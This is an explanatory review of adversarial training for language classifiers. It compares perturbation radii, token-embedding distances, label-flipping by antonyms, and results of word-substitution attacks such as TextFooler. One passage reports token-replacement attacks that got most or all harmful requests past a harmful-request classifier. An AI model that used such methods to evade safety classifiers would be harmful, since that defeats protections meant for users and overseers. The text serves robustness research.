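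Converting a radius back into a number of edits is harder. *CERT-ED* (2024) points out that the radius has no one-to-one correspondence with text edits in Text-CRS, an earlier method that certifies a classifier's answers within a radius in embedding space. The same total movement might cover several swaps between close tokens or not even one between distant tokens.

The norm can also cover more than one sentence. Zhu and colleagues treat QNLI, which matches questions with passages that answer them, as a ranking problem. They add a single perturbation to the joined embeddings of all the candidate pairs. They use ε = 0.15 for both QNLI and RTE, but in RTE the limit applies to one pair of sentences.

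### The scale of the embeddings

Multiplying all of a model's embeddings by 10 and dividing its first-layer weights by 10 leaves its answers on clean text unchanged, but a perturbation of fixed length then has a tenth of its former effect. In BERT, multiplying all the embedding tables by 10 does the same without any change to the weights, because the model rescales each token's summed embedding to a standard size before the first layer. Adversarial training encourages this kind of growth because larger embeddings lower the loss on perturbed sentences, even though they don't make the model any more resistant to changes in the text.

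Miyato and colleagues prevent it by normalising the embeddings:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j\,\big(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2$$

Here v_k is the embedding of word k and f_j is the frequency of word j in the training texts. Each entry of the embedding then has mean 0 and variance 1 over the words of the training texts. A vector of 256 such entries typically has a norm of √256 = 16, and an average IMDB review has a total norm of about 247. The radius of 5 is therefore about 2% of that norm.

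Normalising the embeddings did not improve accuracy by itself. Without adversarial training, the error rate on IMDB was 7.39% with normalised embeddings and 7.33% with unnormalised ones. On DBpedia, the rates were 0.90% and 0.87%, respectively.

Zhu and colleagues do not normalise the embeddings, and fine-tuning updates the embedding table too. It is unclear whether FreeLB makes the embeddings grow, since fine-tuning is short and uses small updates. There is some evidence that longer training can make a perturbation of fixed size less effective. Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, added random noise to BERT's token embeddings so that a company processing the text could not easily read it. In pilot runs, they continued BERT's pre-training on noisy text and let the embedding table change. The same noise was then less likely to push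 an embedding to a different token. This helped the model but weakened the privacy protection, so they froze the table.

Another solution is to make the radius relative. When Zhu and colleagues checked that their search for the worst perturbation was reliable, they set ε to 1% of the norm of the sentence's own embeddings, which adjusts for both scale and length. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) scales random noise separately for each token:

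$$v + \rho\,\mathrm{RMS}(v)\,z$$

RMS(v) is the root mean square of the vector's entries, and z is a vector of standard normal noise. The noise is about ρ times as long as the vector, so at ρ = 0.1 it is about 10% of the vector's length. These experiments used values of ρ from 0.03 to 10.

Setting the radius relative to vector length also has a weakness. Adding the same large vector to every embedding makes them all longer but leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a radius of 10% of a vector's length would reach further towards other words. Miyato and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the mean embedding.

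### Published radii compared

The table converts some published radii into movements of single tokens. The last column assumes a text of 20 tokens and an even split.

| Source | Stated radius | What it limits | Most one token can move | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues, IMDB | 5 | whole perturbation | 5 | 1.12 |
| Sato and colleagues, ordinary version | 5 | whole perturbation | 5 | 1.12 |
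| Sato and colleagues, version aimed at real words | 15 | weights on directions | 47 | varies |
| Zhu and colleagues, eight GLUE tasks | 0.15 to 0.6 | whole perturbation | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.034 to 0.13 |
| Zhu and colleagues, WNLI | 0.01 | whole perturbation | 0.01 | 0.0022 |
| Cohen and colleagues, BERT-base | 0.0001 | each number | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |

Even after this conversion, the rows are not fully comparable because the models' embeddings differ in scale. A movement of 1 is small compared with Miyato and colleagues' normalised vectors of length 16, but it could be large in another model.

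Sato and colleagues' two radii, 5 and 15, are not comparable even with each other, so the larger one does not mean three times the perturbation. In the version aimed at real words, each word's perturbation is a weighted sum of ten directions, each of length 1 and pointing towards a nearby word. The limit of 15 applies to the Euclidean norm of the ten weights. If the directions are at right angles, the perturbation's length equals that norm. If they all point the same way, it can be √10 times as long, which gives the 47 in the table. If they point in opposite directions, they can cancel out.

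Papers also differ on the radius FreeLB uses. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced FreeLB++ and argued that FreeLB's perturbations are too small. They cite Zhu and colleagues for a typical radius of 0.01. But Zhu and colleagues list 0.01 only for WNLI, a small task about what a pronoun refers to, and their other radii are 15 to 60 times larger. Li and colleagues compared radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the first two are smaller than any that Zhu and colleagues used outside WNLI. Li and colleagues also used BERT, while the published FreeLB radii are for RoBERTa. Their experiment still shows the effect of increasing ε, but 0.01 does not represent the original method well.

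In Li and colleagues' tests, the largest of these radii, ε = 1, gave exactly the same results as no limit. They point out that t steps of size α can move a perturbation by at most tα.

### How far it is to another word

The size of a perturbation relative to the distance to other words is more informative than ε alone. Suppose two tokens have embeddings x and w, a distance D apart. Moving x a fraction s of the way towards w leaves it sD from its starting point and (1 − s)D from w, so it is nearer to w than to its starting point once s exceeds one half.

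For a perturbation δ of this token in any direction, the shifted vector is nearer to w when ‖x + δ − w‖² is less than ‖δ‖². Multiplying out the squares gives

$$\frac{\delta\cdot(w-x)}{D} > \frac{D}{2}$$

The left side is the part of δ that points towards w. The perturbed embedding is closer to w than to the original token only if this part is longer than half the distance between the two tokens. A perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token can therefore never make another token the closest one. Whether a longer perturbation does so depends on its direction.

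In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. They used the ℓ∞ norm, so each distance is the largest difference in any single entry. The median was 0.106, and 80% of the distances lay between 0.072 and 0.134. The closest pair was 0.030 apart. To reach the midpoint between a token and its nearest neighbour, a perturbation must change at least one entry by 0.053 for the median token and by 0.015 for the closest pair. Zhang and colleagues used radii of 0.001 and 0.002, which they say represent continuous attacks on the embeddings, not word swaps.

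FreeLB's radius of 0.15 can't be compared directly with the median of 0.106, so the two numbers don't show that FreeLB reaches other words. The radius is a Euclidean distance, while the median is based on the largest difference in any one coordinate. BERT-tiny has 128 numbers per token, so two tokens whose largest coordinate difference is 0.106 can be anywhere from 0.106 to 1.2 apart in Euclidean distance. RoBERTa also has a different embedding table from BERT-tiny.

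The nearest token is often not a synonym. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) used a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB and looked for the single token replacement that moves a review's embeddings least. The tokens it replaced were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. The token chosen for replacement was largely the same across norms, so the choice of norm may affect the size of a distance more than the ranking of neighbours.

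Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, compared the distances between words and their misspellings, synonyms, antonyms, and random pairs of words. The comparison used a toy classifier of toxic comments that represents each word with 32 numbers. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. A radius of 0.001 reached the closest synonyms, and 0.005 overlapped with the main range of synonym distances. In BERT-tiny, a radius of 0.005 would not reach any other token, because even the closest two tokens are six times that distance apart. Thapliyal offers the comparison only as a rough guide, partly because swapping a word changes one position, while the radius lets every position move at once.

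### Distances in BERT and the role of direction

Qu and colleagues report that the average Euclidean distances between tokens were below 2 in a version of BERT with 768 numbers per token. A perturbation of length 1 aimed at another token is therefore typically enough to pass the midpoint between them. Li and colleagues tried a radius of 1 on BERT. A perturbation of that size could turn one token into another if applied entirely to that token, but it moves each word by only 0.15 if spread evenly over the 44 words of an average item in AG News, a set of news articles.

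Random noise has to be much longer to have the same effect. Qu and colleagues added noise to every token and then looked up the nearest row in the embedding table. These are the results for SST, the movie-review data behind SST-2:

| Average length of the noise | Tokens still closest to their original row |
|---|---|
| 4.4 | 95% |
| 5.1 | 85% |
| 6.1 | 64% |
| 7.7 | 34% |
| 10.2 | 11% |
| 15.4 | 2% |

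Noise of length 4.4 moves a token more than twice the average distance to other tokens, yet 95% of tokens remain closest to their original word. By the halfway rule, a token becomes closer to another word only if the noise moves it more than halfway towards that word. In 768 dimensions, a random vector's component towards any particular word is typically 1/√768 of the vector's length. Here that is 0.16, far less than half the distance to most words.

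When noise pushes a token past the midpoint, the resulting word is often unrelated to the original. Noise with an average length of 5.1 changed "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" to "the caleb are kill and will strike circle nerve". With longer noise of 7.7, "emotions" often became a related word such as "emotion" or "moods", but it became 825 different words over 1,000 trials.

For Miyato and colleagues' model, the distance between "good" and "bad" can be estimated from their cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the distance between two vectors of length 1 as √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Under ordinary training, the cosine distance was 0.361, so c is 0.639 and the unit vectors are 0.85 apart. If both words have the typical length of 16,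 they are about 13.6 apart and the midpoint is 6.8 from each word. After adversarial training, the cosine distance was 0.463, which puts the midpoint 7.7 from each word at the same length.

By this estimate, a perturbation within the radius of 5 can't move "good" past the midpoint to "bad", even if it moves no other word in the review. It can only just pass the midpoint between much closer words. After adversarial training, the nearest neighbours of "great" had cosine distances as low as 0.159, which puts the midpoint 4.5 away. The estimate is rough because word vectors can be longer or shorter than 16, but it suggests that Miyato and colleagues' perturbations rarely came near another word.

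A radius too small to reach other words may also exclude the changes an attacker would make. Thapliyal tested a classifier that reads the embeddings of Mamba-130M, a small language model, and flags harmful requests. A gradient attack that could move the whole prompt's embeddings by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 lowered the average score from 3.681 to 3.675, and no request fell below 0, the threshold for flagging. Replacing tokens with nearby ones in the embedding table, in up to ten steps, got 93% of the plainly worded requests past the classifier, and choosing the replacements by gradient got all of them past it. The attacks did not require the new tokens to be synonyms, so some of the altered prompts may no longer have made the same request.

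## How a perturbation can change a sentence's meaning and label

Adversarial training keeps the original label for every perturbation within the radius ε. If ε is large enough for a perturbation to turn the sentence into one with a different correct label, the model learns the wrong label.

### Overlapping regions

"This was a good movie" is positive and "this was a bad movie" is negative. The two sentences have the same embeddings except at one token, so the distance between the sentences is just the distance between the two words:

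$$\|X_{\text{good}} - X_{\text{bad}}\| = \|w_{\text{good}} - w_{\text{bad}}\| = 2r$$

The length of the rest of the text makes no difference, so a whole-sentence radius that is tiny compared with a long review can still be large for one of its words.

The point halfway between the sentences is at distance r from each. If ε is greater than r, this point lies in the allowed regions of both sentences. Training then labels the point "positive" as a perturbation of the first sentence and "negative" as a perturbation of the second, so no classifier can match both labels.

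This conflict sets a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the model assigns probability p to "positive" at the halfway point, its worst-case loss is at least −ln p for the positive sentence and at least −ln(1 − p) for the negative one. The average of these two bounds is lowest at p = ½, where it is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that assigns 50% to every input has the same loss, so no model can do better than guessing on this pair.

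Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with "good" at (4, 1), "bad" at (4, −1) and "superb" at (7, 1). The second number represents sentiment, and the first represents something irrelevant to the label, such as formality. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever the second number is above 0 classifies all three words correctly. With ε = 0.8, it also classifies every perturbed vector correctly, because the second number for "good" never falls below 0.2. With ε = 1.2, both "good" and "bad" can reach (4, 0), so their perturbation regions overlap. With ε = 2, "good" can reach "bad" itself, and training then labels a real negative sentence as positive.

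Even a radius of 2 doesn't reach "superb", which is 3 away from "good". In this example, any radius that includes the harmless swap also includes the harmful one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this distance-oracle misalignment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The oracle is a labeller who always knows the correct label. They prove that finding a distance without this misalignment is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify each new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

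Real training data seldom contains such close pairs. With Miyato and colleagues' normalised embeddings, two unrelated IMDB reviews of average length are about 350 apart, and the radius was 5. The model can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still misclassify the negative version of a positive review, which isn't in the data. Tramèr and colleagues similarly explain that an image model can fit its training set at too large a radius only if the set leaves out some of the inputs that people could label. Ordinary test sets tend to have the same gaps, so clean accuracy may not reveal the problem.

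### Why antonyms are close neighbours

The argument matters most if words with opposite meanings have similar vectors, and they often do. The usual training methods learn a word's vector from the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the shared context brings the vectors for "hot" and "cold" closer together.

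*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The nearest neighbour of "east" was "west". The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", two of which are opposite in meaning to "expensive". The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) concludes that replacing a word with a near neighbour in such a set of vectors usually changes the text's meaning.

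BERT's pre-training also encourages similar embeddings for opposites such as "good" and "bad", since both fit the gap in "this was a … movie". According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), later studies found the same weakness in the embeddings of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, even after large-scale training to recognize which texts belong together.

Mrkšić and colleagues use dictionaries to correct word vectors after training. Their method, counter-fitting, pushes the vectors of antonyms apart until they are at right angles, pulls those of synonyms together, and otherwise tries to preserve each word's neighbourhood. They used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. Afterwards, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" no longer included an antonym, and the rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and people's judgements rose from 0.41 to 0.58. With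 another set of vectors, counter-fitting corrected the similarity of "sunset" and "sunrise", but "bride" and "groom" still ranked as far too similar. TextFooler looks for synonyms in a table of counter-fitted vectors, whereas FreeLB perturbs the model's own embeddings, which have not been corrected this way.

### Where the perturbations go

A nearby antonym matters only if the perturbation moves the word's embedding towards it. This is quite likely with a working classifier, because its loss on a positive review rises as the embedding moves from "good" towards "bad", and gradient steps move in the direction that increases the loss.

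Sato and colleagues used the version of their method that moves each word only towards its ten nearest neighbours. For "better" in a positive review, the strongest direction pointed to "worse", which was one of those neighbours. They note that moving the word in that direction could change the label to negative.

The example from grammatical error detection has a similar fault. A learner had written "practise" where "play" was correct, and the strongest direction in the perturbation pointed from "practise" to "play". The perturbation therefore moved the word towards its correction while training still labelled it an error. Both examples are illustrations selected for the paper, and they show the perturbation's direction but not that it reached the other word.

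In *SemRoDe*, a paper on defending against word-substitution attacks, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran FreeLB++ for about 30 steps of size 5 on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods, then mapped the perturbed vectors back to tokens. The phrase "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors", and "could be" became "xiao ko". They note that a new token may be a synonym but that nothing guarantees it. They also found that adversarial training worked less well when it used enough steps to change tokens often.

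These settings are extreme. Each step was 50 times as long as in FreeLB on MNLI, which takes two steps of 0.1. The perturbation destroyed the meaning, but the label may well still be correct, because the garbled item mentions Tiger Woods and a "No. 1 ranking" and a reader would probably still classify it as sport.

### Vectors that match no word

Sato and colleagues also provide evidence for the main objection to the overlap argument. When they let perturbations go in any direction, these barely pointed towards any word. The best match for the perturbation of "practise" was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY". If a perturbed vector matches no word, it has no meaning that could change and no correct label that the model could get wrong. The definitions of Tramèr and colleagues allow for this, because their ideal labeller can reject an input as belonging to no class. A perturbation counts as changing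 the label only if the perturbed input belongs to a class, and the labeller would reject nearly every point in embedding space.

This objection answers the overlap argument for radii between r and 2r. The point halfway between "good" and "bad" then lies in both regions and gets conflicting labels, but neither sentence lies inside the other's region, so a model can classify both correctly and be wrong only about vectors that no text produces. The overlap still puts a floor under the loss, which encourages less confident answers near both sentences. The objection fails once ε reaches 2r, because the region around one sentence then contains the other.

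Training can also remove the overlap by moving the words' embeddings apart. If "good" shifts to (4, 2) and "bad" to (4, −2), they are 4 apart, so their regions no longer overlap at a radius of 1.2. In Miyato and colleagues' model, "good" and "bad" did move apart. But antonyms that are rare in the training data get few updates, and no embeddings move if the embedding table is frozen.

Overlap is probably uncommon at FreeLB's published radii, which are less than half the typical distance between BERT's token embeddings, although antonyms are closer together than average. It is a more serious concern for FreeLB++, which uses larger perturbations.

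### Models that ignore changes of meaning

A model that has learned to keep the same prediction when an input is perturbed may do so even when the perturbation changes the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. They studied it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because people can check the label of any altered image.

For each of 100 test digits, researchers found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the test image towards it. They changed each pixel by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Forty people then labelled the results. For 37 of the images, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When one of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within the same limit, people saw a new digit in 88% of them.

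On the images where people had changed their answer, a model with ordinary training gave the new label 51% of the time. Five models with defences against small perturbations did so 8% to 27% of the time. A mathematical proof guarantees that another model gives the original label on at least 87% of test images under any perturbation within 0.4. The proof is correct, but the original label is often wrong after the change. Across all 100 automatically altered images, this model gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time.

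Models trained with larger perturbations missed real changes more often, and even those with training radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended model. This weakens the objection about meaningless vectors, because a model's predictions can stay the same when they should change, even for inputs well outside the region it trained on. Training with a radius too small to reach another word may therefore still teach a model to ignore some word changes. However, these results come from images of digits and may not carry over to text. A pixel limit also treats all pixels alike, while gradient steps on embeddings concentrate on a few words.

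Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, ran a similar test on text. One attack is the usual word-substitution attack with supposed synonyms. The other replaces one word with an antonym and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. They attacked BERT on MNLI and on QQP, the duplicate-question task, after four kinds of training. SAFER trains on random synonym swaps, and A2T trains on swaps chosen to fool the model. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

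| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym swaps but made the model more likely to overlook an antonym. With RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T did not have this effect with BERT, and on QQP it reduced antonym errors, so protecting against synonym swaps doesn't always make a model more likely to miss antonyms. SAFER's synonym list may explain its result. Chen and colleagues took the synonyms from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and near neighbours in GloVe include antonyms. Some of the training may therefore have directly taught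 the model to treat opposites as interchangeable.

Their own method, in the last row, adds a penalty that pulls a sentence's internal representation towards a version with synonyms and pushes it away from a version with antonyms:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) + m - d(x, x_{\text{ant}})\big)$$

Here d is the distance between two representations just before the model's final layer, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero once the antonym version is further away than the synonym version by at least m. Adding the penalty cut antonym errors by 40% on MNLI and by nearly two thirds on QQP, with almost no change in clean accuracy, but it removed much of SAFER's protection against synonym swaps. The training and the attack also draw antonyms from the same dictionary, which inflates the measured improvement.

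These experiments trained on word swaps. For embedding perturbations, the most direct evidence is in *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021). It compares ordinary fine-tuning with FreeLB on two kinds of altered text: texts that TextFooler had altered, whose labels should stay the same, and contrast sets, in which people make small edits that do change the correct label. SNLI is an inference dataset similar to MNLI. These are the accuracies:

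| Model and dataset | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, FreeLB | Contrast set, ordinary | Contrast set, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 88.7% | 91.9% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6% | 56.1% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.9% | 95.2% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1% | 58.1% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

FreeLB helped in all four cases where the label stayed the same and hurt in all four where it changed. One review that only the FreeLB model got wrong contains several fond sentences about the Muppets but says the film causes dizziness and is "definitely not for knowledgeable adults". Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treated the few negative phrases as noise.

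The losses are smaller than the gains, and with RoBERTa they are about half a point. The contrast-set scores for ordinary training are the best of five learning rates, chosen on the contrast set, which would exaggerate the losses if FreeLB's learning rate was not chosen the same way. The scores consistently move in the same direction, so some real effect is likely, at least for BERT. The comparison doesn't vary ε, so it can't show whether perturbations reached other words or whether training the model to keep its answers steady was enough to cause the losses.

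Models also make such errors without adversarial training. In the table from Chen and colleagues, ordinary BERT kept its answer after more than half of the antonym swaps on MNLI. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) tested question-answering models on passages with small edits that changed the correct answer. When a model got the original passage right and the edited one wrong, it repeated its original answer 82% of the time.

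### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Adversarial training needs perturbations to be label-preserving, which isn't the same as meaning-preserving. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, separate the two: one compares the original text with the altered text, and the other compares their correct labels. All four combinations occur:

| Change | Task | Same meaning? | Same label? |
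|---|---|---|---|
| "skip the film" to "skip the films" | Sentiment | Nearly | Yes |
| "the weather is great, we should go out" to "the weather is bad, …" | Does it imply "we should have some outdoor activities"? | No | Yes |
| "why" to "wherefore" | Modern or Early Modern English? | Yes | No |
| "unsatisfying thriller" to "satisfying thriller" | Sentiment | No | No |

Whether a perturbation changes the correct label therefore depends on the task as well as the sentence. Moving "east" towards "west" doesn't change whether a review is positive, but it can change whether one sentence implies another. A perturbation radius that preserves the labels in one dataset may not preserve them in another, even with the same embeddings.

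Readers' judgements of altered text show that word swaps meant to preserve a sentence's meaning often change it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, 2.70. In one failure, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that switches its label from positive to negative after that change is arguably right.

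The largest check, *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), applied 14 kinds of attack and alteration to five GLUE tasks. Only about 10% of the examples it generated kept their original label according to at least four of five annotators. This may be partly because it kept only texts that fooled three models at once, and a text whose correct label has changed is especially likely to change the answers of all three.

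Other checks found far fewer problems. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelled 100 altered IMDB reviews, and their accuracy was only 2% lower than on the originals. The length of the reviews probably helps, since one odd word rarely decides the sentiment of a 200-word review. Results also depend on what people are asked. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), people judged TextFooler's texts the most similar to the originals, but a different method did best at keeping the original sentiment. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that the label is still correct.

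*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* also measured how much stricter the limits need to be for readers to agree, on average, that the meaning survived. The attack had to require a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words, instead of TextFooler's 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. With these limits, its success rate against BERT on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Removing only the word-similarity limit raised it back to 87.1%, so most of the successful attacks relied on words that weren't close enough in meaning.

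For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0.9 to a distance of 0.45. Even in an embedding table built to separate antonyms, the swaps that readers accepted covered less than half the distance of the longest ones TextFooler allowed. If the model's own embeddings are no better at separating synonyms from other words, a radius wide enough to cover all of TextFooler's swaps will also cover many that readers would reject.

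## What happens to accuracy and robustness as perturbations grow

Larger perturbations come closer to the word swaps an attacker makes, but they are also more likely to leave a sentence with the wrong label. In 2021, Li and colleagues measured the effect of perturbation size on BERT using their method FreeLB++, which removes FreeLB's limit on the radius and takes more ascent steps. Under the TextFooler attack, FreeLB++ classified 51.5% of news articles correctly, compared with 31.6% for FreeLB and 19.1% for ordinary training. It was also slightly more accurate than either on clean text. Later tests on other models and tasks have given less consistent results.

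### The 2021 benchmark

Researchers had previously tested each defence with their own attack settings, which made the results hard to compare. Li and colleagues ran eleven defences against the same three attacks on AG News and IMDB. TextBugger finds replacement words much as TextFooler does, but it can also misspell words. BERT-Attack uses a BERT model to suggest words that fit the context. All three had to keep to the same limits:

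- The altered text must have a computed similarity of at least 0.84 with the original.
- The attack may consider at most 50 replacements for each word.
- It may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
- It may query the model at most 50 times per word of text.

For an average AG News item of 44 words, this allows 13 changed words and 2,200 queries. The attacks used 307 to 662 queries per item on average, so the query limit probably rarely stopped them. The limit mainly excludes slower searches such as genetic algorithms, which Li and colleagues tried but dropped because they took too long and performed poorly within it.

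*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used readers' judgements to set a minimum similarity of 0.98. The minimum in this benchmark is well below that, so some of the successful attacks probably changed the meaning.

Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and accuracy under attack on 1,000 random test texts. With a sample of that size, an accuracy near 45% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a two-point gap between two defences could easily be due to chance.

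### Larger radii

To isolate the effect of size, they trained BERT on AG News with FreeLB and PGD at three radii and with no limit:

| Method | Radius ε | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| FreeLB | none | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
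| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| PGD | none | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both increase with ε. For FreeLB, only accuracy under TextFooler did, rising by 15 points. Clean accuracy ended half a point lower than it began, and accuracy under BERT-Attack fell and then partly recovered. Both changes are small enough to be noise. In the main comparison, FreeLB had almost the same accuracy under attack as the run with ε = 0.01, but its clean accuracy was 94.7% instead of 95.4%, so clean accuracy can differ more between similar training runs than it does across all the values of ε in this table.

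PGD made most of its gains between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. Its reported accuracy of 45.2% under TextFooler at ε = 1 is doubtful, because Li and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded on 55.3% of the texts it attempted. TextFooler attacks only texts that the model gets right, so the two figures together imply 101% accuracy before the attack. If the success rate is correct, accuracy under attack was about 42.5%, slightly lower than at ε = 0.1.

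A 2022 study shows what happens at an even smaller radius. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained a small BERT model on film reviews using three PGD steps and a radius of 0.003. Clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.6% on short reviews (the MR dataset) and from 93.5% to 93.8% on IMDB. It also rose by about a point on Yelp reviews, which the models had not trained on. Resistance to attack was another matter. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

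| Attack | MR, ordinary | MR, PGD | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.1% | 87.8% | 80.6% | 94.7% |
| PSO | 79.8% | 80.7% | 46.4% | 66.2% |
| BAE | 52.1% | 52.9% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| A2T | 33.8% | 20.9% | 59.5% | 43.0% |

TextFooler and PSO, which searches many combinations of swaps at once, succeeded more often after adversarial training. A2T succeeded less often on both datasets. It is the only one of the four attacks that uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose which word to replace. Adversarial training flattens the loss around the embeddings, so a likely explanation is that the gradient became a worse guide for A2T while the weak points that other attacks find remained.

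### More ascent steps

The results at ε = 1 are identical to those with no limit because the perturbations never reached a length of 1. The number and size of the ascent steps also restrict how far a perturbation can go. Each step adds a vector of length α, and the length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. For a perturbation that starts from zero, this gives

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\delta_{t-1}\| + \alpha \le \|\delta_{t-2}\| + 2\alpha \le \dots \le t\alpha$$

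After t steps of length α, the perturbation is at most tα long, plus the length of any random start. Without a random start, it reaches tα only if every step points in the same direction. If each step is at right angles to the perturbation so far, the length is α√t by the Pythagorean theorem. Thirty steps therefore produce a length of 30α in the first case but only about 5.5α in the second, and even less if some steps undo earlier ones.

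Raising ε without changing α or t thus has no effect beyond a certain point. Other experiments avoid this by tying α to ε. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a study of extracting information from biomedical texts, gives α = ε/T as the usual choice for PGD with T steps. Doubling ε then doubles the size of each step, and the perturbation can just reach the limit if all T steps go in the same direction.

FreeLB++ does not limit the perturbation's radius and controls its size through the number of steps. Li and colleagues varied this number for FreeLB++ and for an unlimited version of PGD. Clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack was highest at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD. With more steps, both measures fell.

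Perturbation sizes in 30-step FreeLB++ and 10-step PGD are closer than the step counts suggest, because PGD trains only on the final perturbation, while FreeLB++ also trains on all the shorter ones before it. If the steps follow a straight path from zero, the perturbations in a 30-step FreeLB++ run average 14.5α in length, compared with 10α for 10-step PGD. If the steps are at right angles to one another, the lengths are 3.6α and 3.2α. The two methods may therefore resist attacks best at a similar perturbation size.

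Training with 30 steps takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB in their main comparison.

### Why too many steps hurt

Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial training explores the space around each example. Training with few steps covers too little of this space for the model to withstand a strong attack. If there are too many steps, the perturbed examples no longer resemble the originals, and training on them makes the model worse at handling real text.

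Between 5 and 30 steps, FreeLB++ lost clean accuracy while its accuracy under attack was still rising. Perturbations large enough to reduce accuracy on ordinary text can therefore still help against attacks. An explanation of these results must include at least two separate effects.

Training on examples unlike real data may not in itself harm a model. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, compared perturbations at different layers of the network and estimated how many independent directions the data vary in at each layer. In BERT and RoBERTa this number is high in the first layer, so a perturbation there tends to stay in the region that real texts occupy. It is lower in the last layers, where a perturbation is more likely to leave that region. On Yelp reviews, moving the perturbation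 to later layers increased accuracy under TextFooler and left clean accuracy about the same. Clean accuracy should have fallen if examples unlike real data always made a model worse.

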